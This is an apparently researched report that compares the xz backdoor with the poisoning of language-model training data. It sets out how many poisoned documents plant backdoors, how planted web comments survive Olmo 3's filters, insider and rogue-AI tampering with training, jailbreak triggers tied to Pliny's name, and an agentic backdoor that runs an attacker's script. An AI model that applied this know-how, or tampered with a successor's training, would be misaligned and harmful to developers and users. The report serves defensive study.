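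Google's OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing xz, or testing it automatically with random input. In July 2023 Jia Tan asked the service to leave ifunc out of its xz builds, saying it clashed with one of the error-checking tools. A bot marked the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact with a history of contributions, and it was quickly approved. Lins and colleagues treat this as preparation for the attack, and a Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their projects the service tests. The request may not have mattered much, because the repository never contained the code that activated the backdoor. A fuzzer testing a build from the repository would have tested a clean library.

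Signature checks missed the backdoor because the signatures were genuine. Jia Tan had the authority to sign releases and signed the malicious ones. Debian's tools check that a downloaded file matches its signature, which proves only that the holder of a certain key approved that exact file.

Distribution packagers were the last people who might have read the tarball. Kekäläinen's audit concluded that a diligent packager following Debian's best practices could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor. Even the tarball for version 5.8.1, a clean release from 2025, contains a configure script of 26,434 lines and dozens of other generated files that are not in the repository, so a new helper file among them is normal. The one clue in 5.6.0 was that the altered helper had version number 30, while other Debian packages contained versions 3 or 5, but nobody routinely compares those numbers.

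Most distributions did not look for malicious code in other ways either. For *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024), Vu, Dunlap and colleagues interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions. Before the xz attack, these distributions had mostly relied on signatures and on reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces bit-for-bit identical files. Only Wolfi, a young distribution whose owner employs three of the researchers, scanned packages for malware.

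Several of the maintainers credited one safeguard, the months that new versions spend in test branches before they reach stable releases. That delay limited the backdoor's spread while Freund happened to be running benchmarks, but it did not detect anything in xz.

### Remedies judged against this attack

**Building from the repository.** Distributions could ignore maintainers' tarballs and build from the repository. This would have kept out the backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and Arch Linux switched to this method on 28 March. Few packages were built that way at the time. Of about 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on, Lins and colleagues found only 10 that used an archive generated directly from the repository. For nine others, they could not establish where the code came from.

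On a Debian mailing list, Bernat (2024, *Validating tarballs against git repositories*) doubted that the change would have prevented the attack, because the attackers would have put the missing file in the repository instead. The reply was that more developers now build and test from the repository than from tarballs. Bernat is right that determined attackers could have adapted, but it would have been harder. The xz project deliberately kept generated helper files out of its repository, so a commit adding one would have broken a rule that Collin knew well.

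Distributions cannot always build from repository snapshots instead of release tarballs. Maintainers of the NixOS distribution usually build from snapshots, but they used Jia Tan's tarball for xz. Malka, a NixOS developer, attributes this to a circular dependency, in which building xz from the repository requires autoconf, and building autoconf requires xz to unpack its source.

Reproducible builds alone would not have helped, because everyone who started from the malicious tarball would have reproduced the backdoor. Malka therefore proposed building xz twice, once from the tarball and once from the repository, and comparing the resulting libraries. When he tried this with the backdoored version on NixOS, his own distribution, the two libraries were identical, because the hidden script stopped unless it was running in a Debian or RPM package build. After he set a variable that made the build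 look like an RPM build, the tarball's library was 48 kilobytes larger and contained functions that the other lacked. The same comparison would probably have exposed the backdoor on Fedora or Debian.

Projects can also make the tarball reproducible, as PostgreSQL has done, so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository and compare. Josefsson's *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* argues for this check because auditing the differences by hand is hard and boring. The check would have revealed the altered helper file. However, a project's maintainers have to set it up, and Jia Tan was one of the xz maintainers.

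Lins and colleagues suggest that projects store the commands that create test files instead of the files themselves. Under this rule, Jia Tan would have needed a readable program that produced 31 kilobytes of encrypted machine code, which would have been much harder to explain than a file of apparent noise. The March commit claimed that a constant seed would let others recreate the new files, and a reviewer applying the rule would have asked for the generator. Many of the older, handmade xz samples would also break the rule, and Kekäläinen defends such files because they catch real errors in decompression.

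A narrower rule, that test data must not change the finished program, might be enough. smurf (2024), another commenter on LWN, objected less to binary test data than to a build that allows such changes. A distribution that removed the test folder before compiling would have broken this attack, though it would then have had to run the tests separately. But the attackers might have hidden the code elsewhere, since xz tarballs contain other binary files, such as compiled translations.

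GitHub can require a second authorised person to approve each change. On xz that person would have been Collin, who missed the stray full stop that disabled Landlock and could not have read the test files any better than anyone else. The rule would also not have covered the helper file that started the attack, because that file was never committed. A larger group of reviewers would help more, but volunteers have to find the time, and an attacker who invents complaining users can also invent a helpful reviewer.

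Some systems accept a release only if a minimum number of trusted people have signed it. In *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, a study of software for robots, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that this protects against one dishonest signer but not against a group of signers who are dishonest together. Their experiments covered only attackers without a valid trusted key and attempts to install outdated versions, so they did not test the protection against a dishonest signer.

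A second signature on the xz release would have helped only if the signer had checked the tarball first. Collin had already rebuilt one of Jia Tan's tarballs, version 5.4.5. If he had done the same with 5.6.0, the altered helper would have differed from the one his own computer produced.

Lins and colleagues consider requiring new maintainers to prove their identity, as Debian already requires of its packagers at in-person meetings. They concede that attackers can steal identities or bribe the people who hold them. The maintainers Vu and colleagues interviewed were all hostile to identity checks, which they thought were ineffective and a poor fit for their communities.

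Another approach is to score contributors' behaviour. In *Beneath the Mask*, published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Nealon (2025) asks whether contribution records can expose a malicious persona, and notes that Jia Tan merged the backdoored version without anyone else's approval. Unapproved merges are easy to count, but most work on a project with two maintainers is merged that way. Przymus and Durieux list other possible signs, including a sudden change in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project, but find them hard to tell apart from the habits of a keen newcomer.

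In the months after Hans Jansen proposed the ifunc change, 24 developers were active on the project, and 19 of them had GitHub accounts from before 2021. A rule that flagged newer accounts would have picked out about five people, including Jansen. Applied to every open-source project, the same rule would flag a very large number of honest beginners.

OpenSSH's developers wrote their own code for notifying systemd, so distributions no longer need to load a systemd library, and with it liblzma, into sshd. Solar Designer (2024) announced this in April on the mailing list where Freund had published his report. The change would have defeated the backdoor, but it protects only sshd, and only from liblzma. Lins and colleagues suggest a more general defense, in which programs run outside libraries in separate processes that cannot touch the main program's memory. Web browsers already isolate some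 of their parts this way, but doing so takes developers considerable time.

### Software that searches for malicious code

Scanners could check some of the code that people did not read. Vu and colleagues tested several on 30 old samples of malicious code and on the source of more than 1,700 Wolfi packages that they assumed to be harmless. VirusTotal, a service that combines dozens of commercial scanners, flagged 22 of the 30 samples and about 3% of the Wolfi packages. OSS-Detect-Backdoor, a free tool, flagged 29 samples but also more than half of the Wolfi packages. Vu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which administrators of software registries wanted false alarms on fewer than 0.01% of packages.

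An alternative is to compare each version with the one before and examine only the changes. Wolfi does this with its own scanner, Malcontent, and blocks an update until someone has looked at any serious new alert. In a test with 40 pairs of successive versions, Malcontent flagged four of the ten updates that introduced malware and eight of the 30 others. Its developers updated its rules after the xz attack to detect that backdoor.

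Language models can also compare versions of a program. In *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) compiled liblzma from versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0 and used a program to list the 79 functions that differed. A model read each function's reconstructed code, summarized it, and rated how sensitive the function was, based on factors such as whether it reached the network or altered system files. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 10. They then gave the five highest-scoring functions to a model, which had to classify the update as malicious or benign.

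GPT-5 classified the update as malicious, whether it worked from its own summaries or from those of GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper model. GPT-5 mini also classified the update correctly when it used GPT-5's summaries, but classified it as benign when it used its own. Both models had ranked the backdoor's functions among the five most sensitive, so GPT-5 mini had the evidence but reached the wrong conclusion. GPT-5's summaries described the code as untypical of liblzma, which shows that the models had identified the library.

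The experiment shows that the compiled library contained enough evidence for a model to recognise the backdoor without a person reading all 79 functions. It does not show that GPT-5 would have raised the alarm in February 2024, because the attack had been public for more than a year when the study appeared and GPT-5 may have learned about it in training. Udeshi and colleagues also did not report how GPT-5 judged an honest update of xz, and a model that labelled every update malicious would have passed this test.

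Their larger benchmark, which left out GPT-5 because of the cost, is more informative about false alarms. They inserted three kinds of malware into six open-source programs and produced 392 updates, of which 98 were clean. In its best configuration, GPT-5 mini caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of the updates it flagged were malicious. The 98% depends on three-quarters of the updates being malicious. These figures imply that GPT-5 mini flagged about four of the 98 clean updates. At that rate, a distribution that checked 1,000 clean updates would get about 40 false alarms. Newer models would probably do better, but only tests on unfamiliar attacks mixed with many clean updates could measure by how much.

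### Learning from an attack that failed

All these judgements are based on xz, which was found because of a half-second delay. Kekäläinen expects that without the delay, the backdoor would have stayed hidden for months or years. If the attackers had found a faster way to locate the login check, Freund would not have noticed unusual processor use and would have had no reason to look at liblzma. A remedy that would have caught xz may therefore fail against a more careful attack, and future attackers can read the same analyses as defenders.

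Lins and colleagues think the security community must assume that similarly sophisticated attacks are under way in other projects and products, including closed-source ones. Kekäläinen fears that Debian may contain similar backdoors, but knows of none. The interviewed maintainers did not expect xz to be an isolated case either. These are informed guesses, because undetected attacks leave no record and the one known attack doesn't show whether there are a handful of others or none.

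The same problem makes it hard to see when ordinary checks succeed. A maintainer who rejects an odd patch from a newcomer may never learn that it was the start of an attack. The xz record therefore shows that review, fuzzing, signatures and packaging failed on this occasion, but not how often they work.

Xz also received much more attention after the backdoor was disclosed. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 developers active on the project during the last phase of the attack and 322 people who took part after the disclosure. The later group knew which files to examine from Freund's report.

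## Who reads a training corpus and who can change it

Readers of a pretraining corpus have no equivalent of Freund's report to show them where to start. Olmo 3's corpus has 3.87 billion documents, and software does nearly all the inspecting. An insider's advantage over an outsider in poisoning the corpus depends on what that software removes and who can add documents after it has run.

### What the filters look at

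In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the rules and the language filter check only surface features, such as length and repetition. Deduplication does not remove text that appears once. The quality classifier gives a page a high score if it resembles a helpful answer, even if the answer is false. In one test, Graf and colleagues planted a comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it passed every filter.

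The Olmo team checked academic PDFs more closely, mainly to protect privacy. It collected 238 million of them and kept 108 million. Human annotators helped decide which types of document people do not mean to publish, such as bank statements, and which personal details should count against a document. One language model then read the first page of each PDF, and another read the first 5,000 characters. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs that reached it. It is the only step in the main account of the pretraining data in which people judged documents, and they did so to write the rules.

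Developers can also read random samples, which works well for finding faults that affect many documents, such as a broken text extractor, but is nearly useless for finding a few hundred poisoned ones. In published experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If an insider added that many to the finished Olmo 3 corpus, about one document in 15.5 million would be poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 random documents would have roughly one chance in 1,500 of seeing any of the 250, and would have to read almost 11 million for an even chance. A reader who came across one would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

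People choose the datasets for the later stages of training, but mostly by results. To test a candidate dataset for mid-training, the Olmo team usually trained the model a little further on 5 billion tokens from the dataset and 5 billion of web text, then compared its test scores with those of a model trained only on web text. In 80 such runs, they tested 25 sources of mathematics and kept five. Choosing datasets that raise scores is a sensible way to build a good model but a poor way to find an attack.

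*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that this test would probably miss. The attacker publishes a dataset of worked reasoning in which the questions, main logic and final answers are all sound, but hides a behaviour in the reasoning. Models trained on it do well on standard benchmarks and also learn the hidden behaviour, which appears only on certain tasks.

Even companies that let anyone download their models tend to keep the training data private. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open research on reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, starts from models whose developers do not reveal their pretraining or mid-training data. Graf and colleagues warn that the major laboratories may crawl different pages and filter them differently. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone at those companies reads more of the corpus than the Olmo team did.

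Keeping a corpus and its filters secret stops attackers from testing their text against the filters. But it also means outsiders cannot check the corpus as Freund checked xz, when he compared the published tarball with the public repository.

### How much of a stranger's text gets through

Graf and colleagues measured how hard this kind of pipeline makes things for an outsider. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that text planted on the web ends up in a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

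P(included) = P(page accepts planted text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The researchers first scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Next, in their own copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then extracted the text with the tool that the Olmo team used. The tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they ran the pages through Olmo 3's filters. The rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of those, leaving 5.5% of the pages. Deduplication did not change that figure.

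The overall chance is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Dividing 250 documents by that figure gives roughly 190,000 attempts, which the filters would reduce as follows:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 190,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes the rules | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
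| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

Graf and colleagues allow for a lower chance of inclusion than they measured and give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

The figure of 190,000 attempts overstates the difficulty of the attack in one respect, because almost 97% of them fall on pages with no comment section. An attacker would skip those pages and post closer to 6,500 comments. In other respects, the estimate makes the attack look easier than it is. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections had a form that accepted comments without an account. Some sites block automated posts in ways that a stored copy of the page does not show. The study also began with pages that Common Crawl had already copied, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears.

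The planted text made little difference to whether a page passed. Pages with planted text survived the filters 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2% of the time, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score whole pages, and the site owner wrote most of each page.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, and the pass rate did not rise significantly. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an attacker who has studied a company's filters will write text that gets past them. This result suggests that such knowledge helps little if the attacker can only add a comment to another person's page, though it may help much more if the attacker writes the whole document.

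Some developers use a language model to rephrase web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on planted pages, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each paragraph in the style of an encyclopaedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents. A meaningless trigger string survived in only 6.7%, and strings of random characters in about 1%. Rephrasing would therefore remove most triggers of this kind planted by outsiders but leave most slanted opinions in place.

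Attackers could not use advertisements to put text into the corpus. The researchers checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages and found no text advertisements, because websites load advertisements separately from the page that the crawler copies.

An insider who can write to the finished corpus needs to add 250 poisoned documents, but does not have to find comment forms, pass filters or get the text through rephrasing. Graf and colleagues propose defences such as handling comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages with open forms, and comparing successive copies of a page. All of these act before the corpus is finished, so none would stop this insider.

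### Who has write access

The engineers who collect, filter and mix the data have the most direct access. They can add documents and change the programs that choose documents. Banerjee and Aarne describe an insider who replaces a filter with a less accurate one, or spoils the data used to train it, so that poisoned documents from outside get through. They worry about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, and about junior engineers, who work on the data directly and attract less attention.

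Vendors and their contractors can also change what a model learns. Developers buy data from companies such as Scale AI, and most post-training data comes from private sources like these, where an outsider cannot easily plant anything. Banerjee and Aarne suspect, without offering measurements, that developers check this data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks from the web and may underestimate insiders.

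People who maintain public datasets can change a developer's corpus without working for the developer or selling it data. Olmo 3's LaTeX research papers came from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, whose builders had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama. Someone who altered the papers in RedPajama before they were copied could have changed Olmo 3's corpus without dealing with the Allen Institute. Olmo 3's mid-training mix also contains about 3.4 billion tokens of reasoning from Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron models.

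Other datasets store only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content from those addresses. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and control what later users download from them.

AI systems now write to corpora as well. They write much of the code at AI developers and produce much of the text for the later stages of training, as they did for Olmo 3. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a rogue employee or a rogue model could poison the synthetic pretraining data or test material that it helps produce, or could corrupt the training code. Banerjee and Aarne add that a model whose goals differ from its developer's might tamper with the training of its successor. If an agent works with an employee's permissions, a log that records only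 the account will attribute the agent's changes to the employee.

Banerjee and Aarne, who wrote their study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, assess four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Motive | Way in | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Rivalry, intelligence, sabotage | Hacking, recruited insiders, suppliers | Most likely |
| Insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | Direct access to data and training systems | Moderately likely |
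| Misaligned AI agent | Goals that emerged in training | Direct access to data and training systems | Possible in the near future |
| Terrorist group | Political or military advantage | Public datasets | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed |

The ranking leaves out ordinary criminals, who could earn more from ransomware or from stealing the model. The ranking of states rests on a record of attacks on nuclear and industrial systems. The other rankings rest mostly on motive and opportunity, because there are so few past cases. The first two rows overlap, since a state can recruit an employee or help one get hired. An attacker like Jia Tan, whose employer nobody has identified, could belong in either.

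Fear of prosecution should deter some insiders. US economic espionage law clearly covers employees who act for a foreign government. For anyone else, Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no court that has applied it to an employee who used authorised access to subvert a model.

### Controls on changing the data

Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting stored data with write-once storage, approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset, and regular checks of each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. They also want developers to log every filter and transformation, record the source address and time of each web document, and note which model generated each synthetic document.

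Write-once storage and hashes protect data only after it is stored, so they would also preserve a document that was already poisoned, just as a valid signature protected the malicious xz tarball. Approval by a second person helps more, because an insider then has to deceive a colleague. But the colleague cannot read a batch of millions of documents and will probably approve it based on a description and some test scores. Logs and records of origin become useful later, when a developer suspects a problem and needs to find which documents arrived by an unusual route.

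Banerjee and Aarne also propose two measures to protect the filters. Developers can plant known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them, which would expose an insider who had weakened a filter. Developers can also have different teams build different filters, so that no single employee understands them all. Banerjee and Aarne concede that this second measure slows work down and concentrates knowledge in a few people. They say many of their measures would make developers less productive, which discourages companies from adopting them.

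In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models throughout development, including "as appropriate, before and during training". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* cites this promise. It could cover an insider who poisons data, but it leaves each company to decide how to control changes to a dataset. Banerjee and Aarne think that the theft of model parameters has received more attention than tampering. The research organisation RAND has published a framework of security levels against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering.

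### Recorded cases

No insider is publicly confirmed to have planted documents in a language model's training corpus. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since few people outside the companies that train models can inspect a corpus, and a victim has little reason to publicise an attack. In the cases on record, either text from outsiders seems to have reached a model or insiders damaged training in some other way.

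The evidence for the well-known DeepSeek R1 case is weaker than later accounts suggest. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that R1 dropped its safety restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny's work on freeing models from them, even without an internet connection. They concluded that R1 had learned from Pliny's public GitHub collection of jailbreak prompts, which covered more than 25 models.

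The report cites no statement from DeepSeek and no inspection of its data. As confirmation, it lists a social media post in which Figueroa called the incident data poisoning. The conclusion is plausible, because a popular GitHub collection could easily enter a corpus. But R1 might have responded the same way to a prompt that named an invented person, and the report describes no such test.

Accounts also differ on intent. Banerjee and Aarne's wording suggests that Pliny attacked R1 deliberately. The original report says that the text reached R1, but not that Pliny published it for that purpose. Pliny did claim to have planted text online months ahead to attack a different model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. According to The Stack, a technology news site, that attack worked through the model's search tool, so it didn't depend on training data.

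Something similar happened to Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In a separate post, Banerjee reports that a prompt containing little more than Pliny's name was enough to remove the model's safety restrictions, and attributes this to training on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's prompts were common. Banerjee calls the backdoor inadvertent and says there is no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories. If this explanation is right, ordinary public text can create a working trigger in a commercial model without anyone intending it.

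Banerjee is more sceptical about Russia's Pravda network, a clearly deliberate campaign. The network has published millions of articles on about 150 websites, in a form that suits AI crawlers. In one preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated its disinformation, and chatbots mentioned its sites almost only when answering narrow questions on which little reliable material existed. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training corpora and changed how models behave.

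The closest known case to an insider tampering with what goes into training happened at ByteDance, though the two sides disagree about most of it. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that ByteDance had dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with model training. The company called rumours of 8,000 affected processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", and said the interference had not affected its large models. It then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) (Insurance Journal, 2024).

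Tian first gave a full account on a podcast in October 2026. According to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026), Tian admitted using a program written by GPT to stop another intern's training runs about five times in ten days, in retaliation for that intern's treatment of colleagues. Tian denied poisoning anything. By then, a court had ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit the internship wages.

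Former colleagues published a very different account on GitHub within a day, and five people signed it with their real names. According to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), they allege that the sabotage lasted from March to late July 2024 and began with LlamaGen, an image-generation project. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) explains that LlamaGen trained on numerical summaries of text that another model had computed in advance, and that the team kept these on a server shared by the whole group. The colleagues allege that Tian added noise to the parameters of the model that produced the summaries, which would have corrupted LlamaGen's training inputs.

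They also accuse Tian of attacking Goku, a video-generation project, by changing the training program so that the model learned in the wrong direction while its logs looked normal. Training programs usually shuffle their data in an order that engineers can repeat to reproduce a fault. The colleagues say Tian made the order depend on the clock, so nobody could reproduce the failures.

凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the GitHub profiles of several signatories and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku work. That supports their claim to have been there, but not every detail of their account. Tian had not answered the new allegations by mid-October, and ByteDance's appeal against the court's decision was still pending.

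Tian's own admission establishes that an intern could stop a colleague's training run. The allegation about training inputs, which matters most for data poisoning, rests only on the colleagues' account. Even in that account, the aim was to make training fail, and the failures kept engineers searching for months until, they say, they caught Tian in the act. Someone planting a backdoor needs training to succeed, so colleagues would have no such reason to investigate.

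An algorithm engineer surnamed Wang received a prison sentence of five years and ten months in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, an automatically generated news brief, reports that Wang mistakenly deleted 89 terabytes of training data belonging to a company's AI games department after logging in without permission to a cluster the company had taken out of use. If so, one engineer's access was enough to destroy a department's training data. The loss was hard to miss because training stopped, but the company might not have noticed a few hundred documents added to the same store, since they would not have interrupted training.

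In July 2025, xAI had to explain why Grok had been posting offensive replies on X. Willison (2025) reproduces the company's explanation, which traced the behaviour to a few lines in the prompt, the written instructions that Grok receives before it answers. One line told it to reply to posts "just like a human". The incident did not involve training data, but it shows how much easier a prompt is to investigate. The prompt was short enough to read in full, and xAI could quote the lines responsible. To trace a habit learned from a few hundred documents among billions, a developer would need a record of who had added them.

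## What poisoning experiments show about small amounts of data

Until 2025, researchers usually described a poisoning attack by the share of the corpus that the attacker controlled. In a 2024 study of pretraining, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors with several kinds of payload by poisoning 0.1% of the data. If an attacker always needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. In Olmo 3's corpus, 0.1% is almost 6 billion tokens.

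Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for a simple backdoor. They noted that Zhang's group had trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the 2024 results could not show what happens when the corpus grows with the model.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power most efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the corpus and trained every version three times with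 different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The experiment used a crude backdoor, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random text. The team chose gibberish because they could test for it during pretraining, before a model had learned to follow instructions.

The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the backdoor never worked.

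The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. That total stayed the same while the corpus grew:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 420,000 poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after about the same fraction of their training, most clearly with 500 poisoned documents. The team had spread the documents evenly through the training data, so models at the same point in training had processed the same number of them.

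Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger corpus offers more places to plant text while the number of documents needed barely changes. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the corpus.

The experiments give strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant over this twentyfold range of corpus sizes, but weaker evidence of danger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. The threshold is also imprecise, because the team tested no number of documents between 100 and 250.

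### Other payloads need other numbers

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They started from Pythia, a public model of 6.9 billion parameters with published copies saved at many points in its training, and resumed training with poisoned text, varying its share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, the fraction of triggered test prompts that activated the backdoor, depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data.

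The team also poisoned copies of Pythia saved a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and near the end. Four batches made entirely of poisoned text, about 4,000 examples, were enough each time, so earlier training on clean text did not protect the models. That is many more than 250 examples, perhaps partly because the poison was so concentrated. The team found that each poisoned example was less effective when more of them were in the same batch.

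The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the language-switching backdoor fire more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, the payload was obedience to harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to those results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

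attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by about four. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the range they tested, so this one may not hold beyond it.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a higher threshold for a backdoor that makes an agent use its tools in ways the user did not request. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, each used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. A run counted as successful if the backdoor fired on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant"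 only in that adding clean data barely changes it. It still varies from a few dozen to thousands, depending on the payload, the training method and the definition of success.

Clean data can even help the attacker by training the model not to activate the backdoor when the trigger is absent. In the *SilentCall* runs, 36 of the successful models had trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and in 31 of those, the backdoor activated on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

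Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found cases in which poisoned examples did almost nothing until the researchers added clean ones. In one test, a model fine-tuned only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as the untrained model. Diluting the poison to 20% of the data raised the rate to 16% when the trigger was present and did not change it when the trigger was absent.

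Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If every example contains the trigger, training cannot separate the effect of the trigger from that of the task, and it tends to tie the behavior to the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger makes it possible to separate the two. Clarke and colleagues showed this only in small models with datasets built for the purpose, so it may be rare in practice, but a developer cannot assume that diluting poisoned data with clean data is harmless.

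### What later training removes

An attacker who poisons a pretraining corpus needs the backdoor to survive all later training. The best-known early evidence on persistence came from backdoors planted after pretraining. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by inserting security holes into code. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, these backdoors survived standard post-training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Zhang's group poisoned the pretraining data itself. Their backdoor that produced gibberish survived post-training, but one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

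Souly and colleagues found that their German backdoor faded slowly when they trained Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, even though the backdoor had worked almost perfectly with every mixture before the clean training. Because they compared only three mixtures, they drew no general rule.

Souly and colleagues then trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. Bringing the rate below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo took at least 100 such examples. This test strongly favoured the defender, because the new examples taught the opposite of the payload. A developer unaware of the backdoor would include such examples only by luck. They do not claim to have shown an attack that survives realistic post-training.

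### A backdoor that survived to the finished agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested persistence with a more dangerous payload. They pretrained three models with Alibaba's Qwen3 architecture (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters), each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents on many topics. They then trained each model as a command-line agent, which carries out a user's requests by typing commands. This training used only clean data and followed the same three stages as Olmo 3's post-training: example answers, paired answers and practice tasks.

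The payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time, so a single memorised command gives them lasting control over the user's machine.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text, a kind of file path that would already exist on the target's machines, so the attacker would not have to place anything after training.

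A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives the average attack success rate after all post-training, with the lowest and highest of three runs in brackets.

| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
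| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

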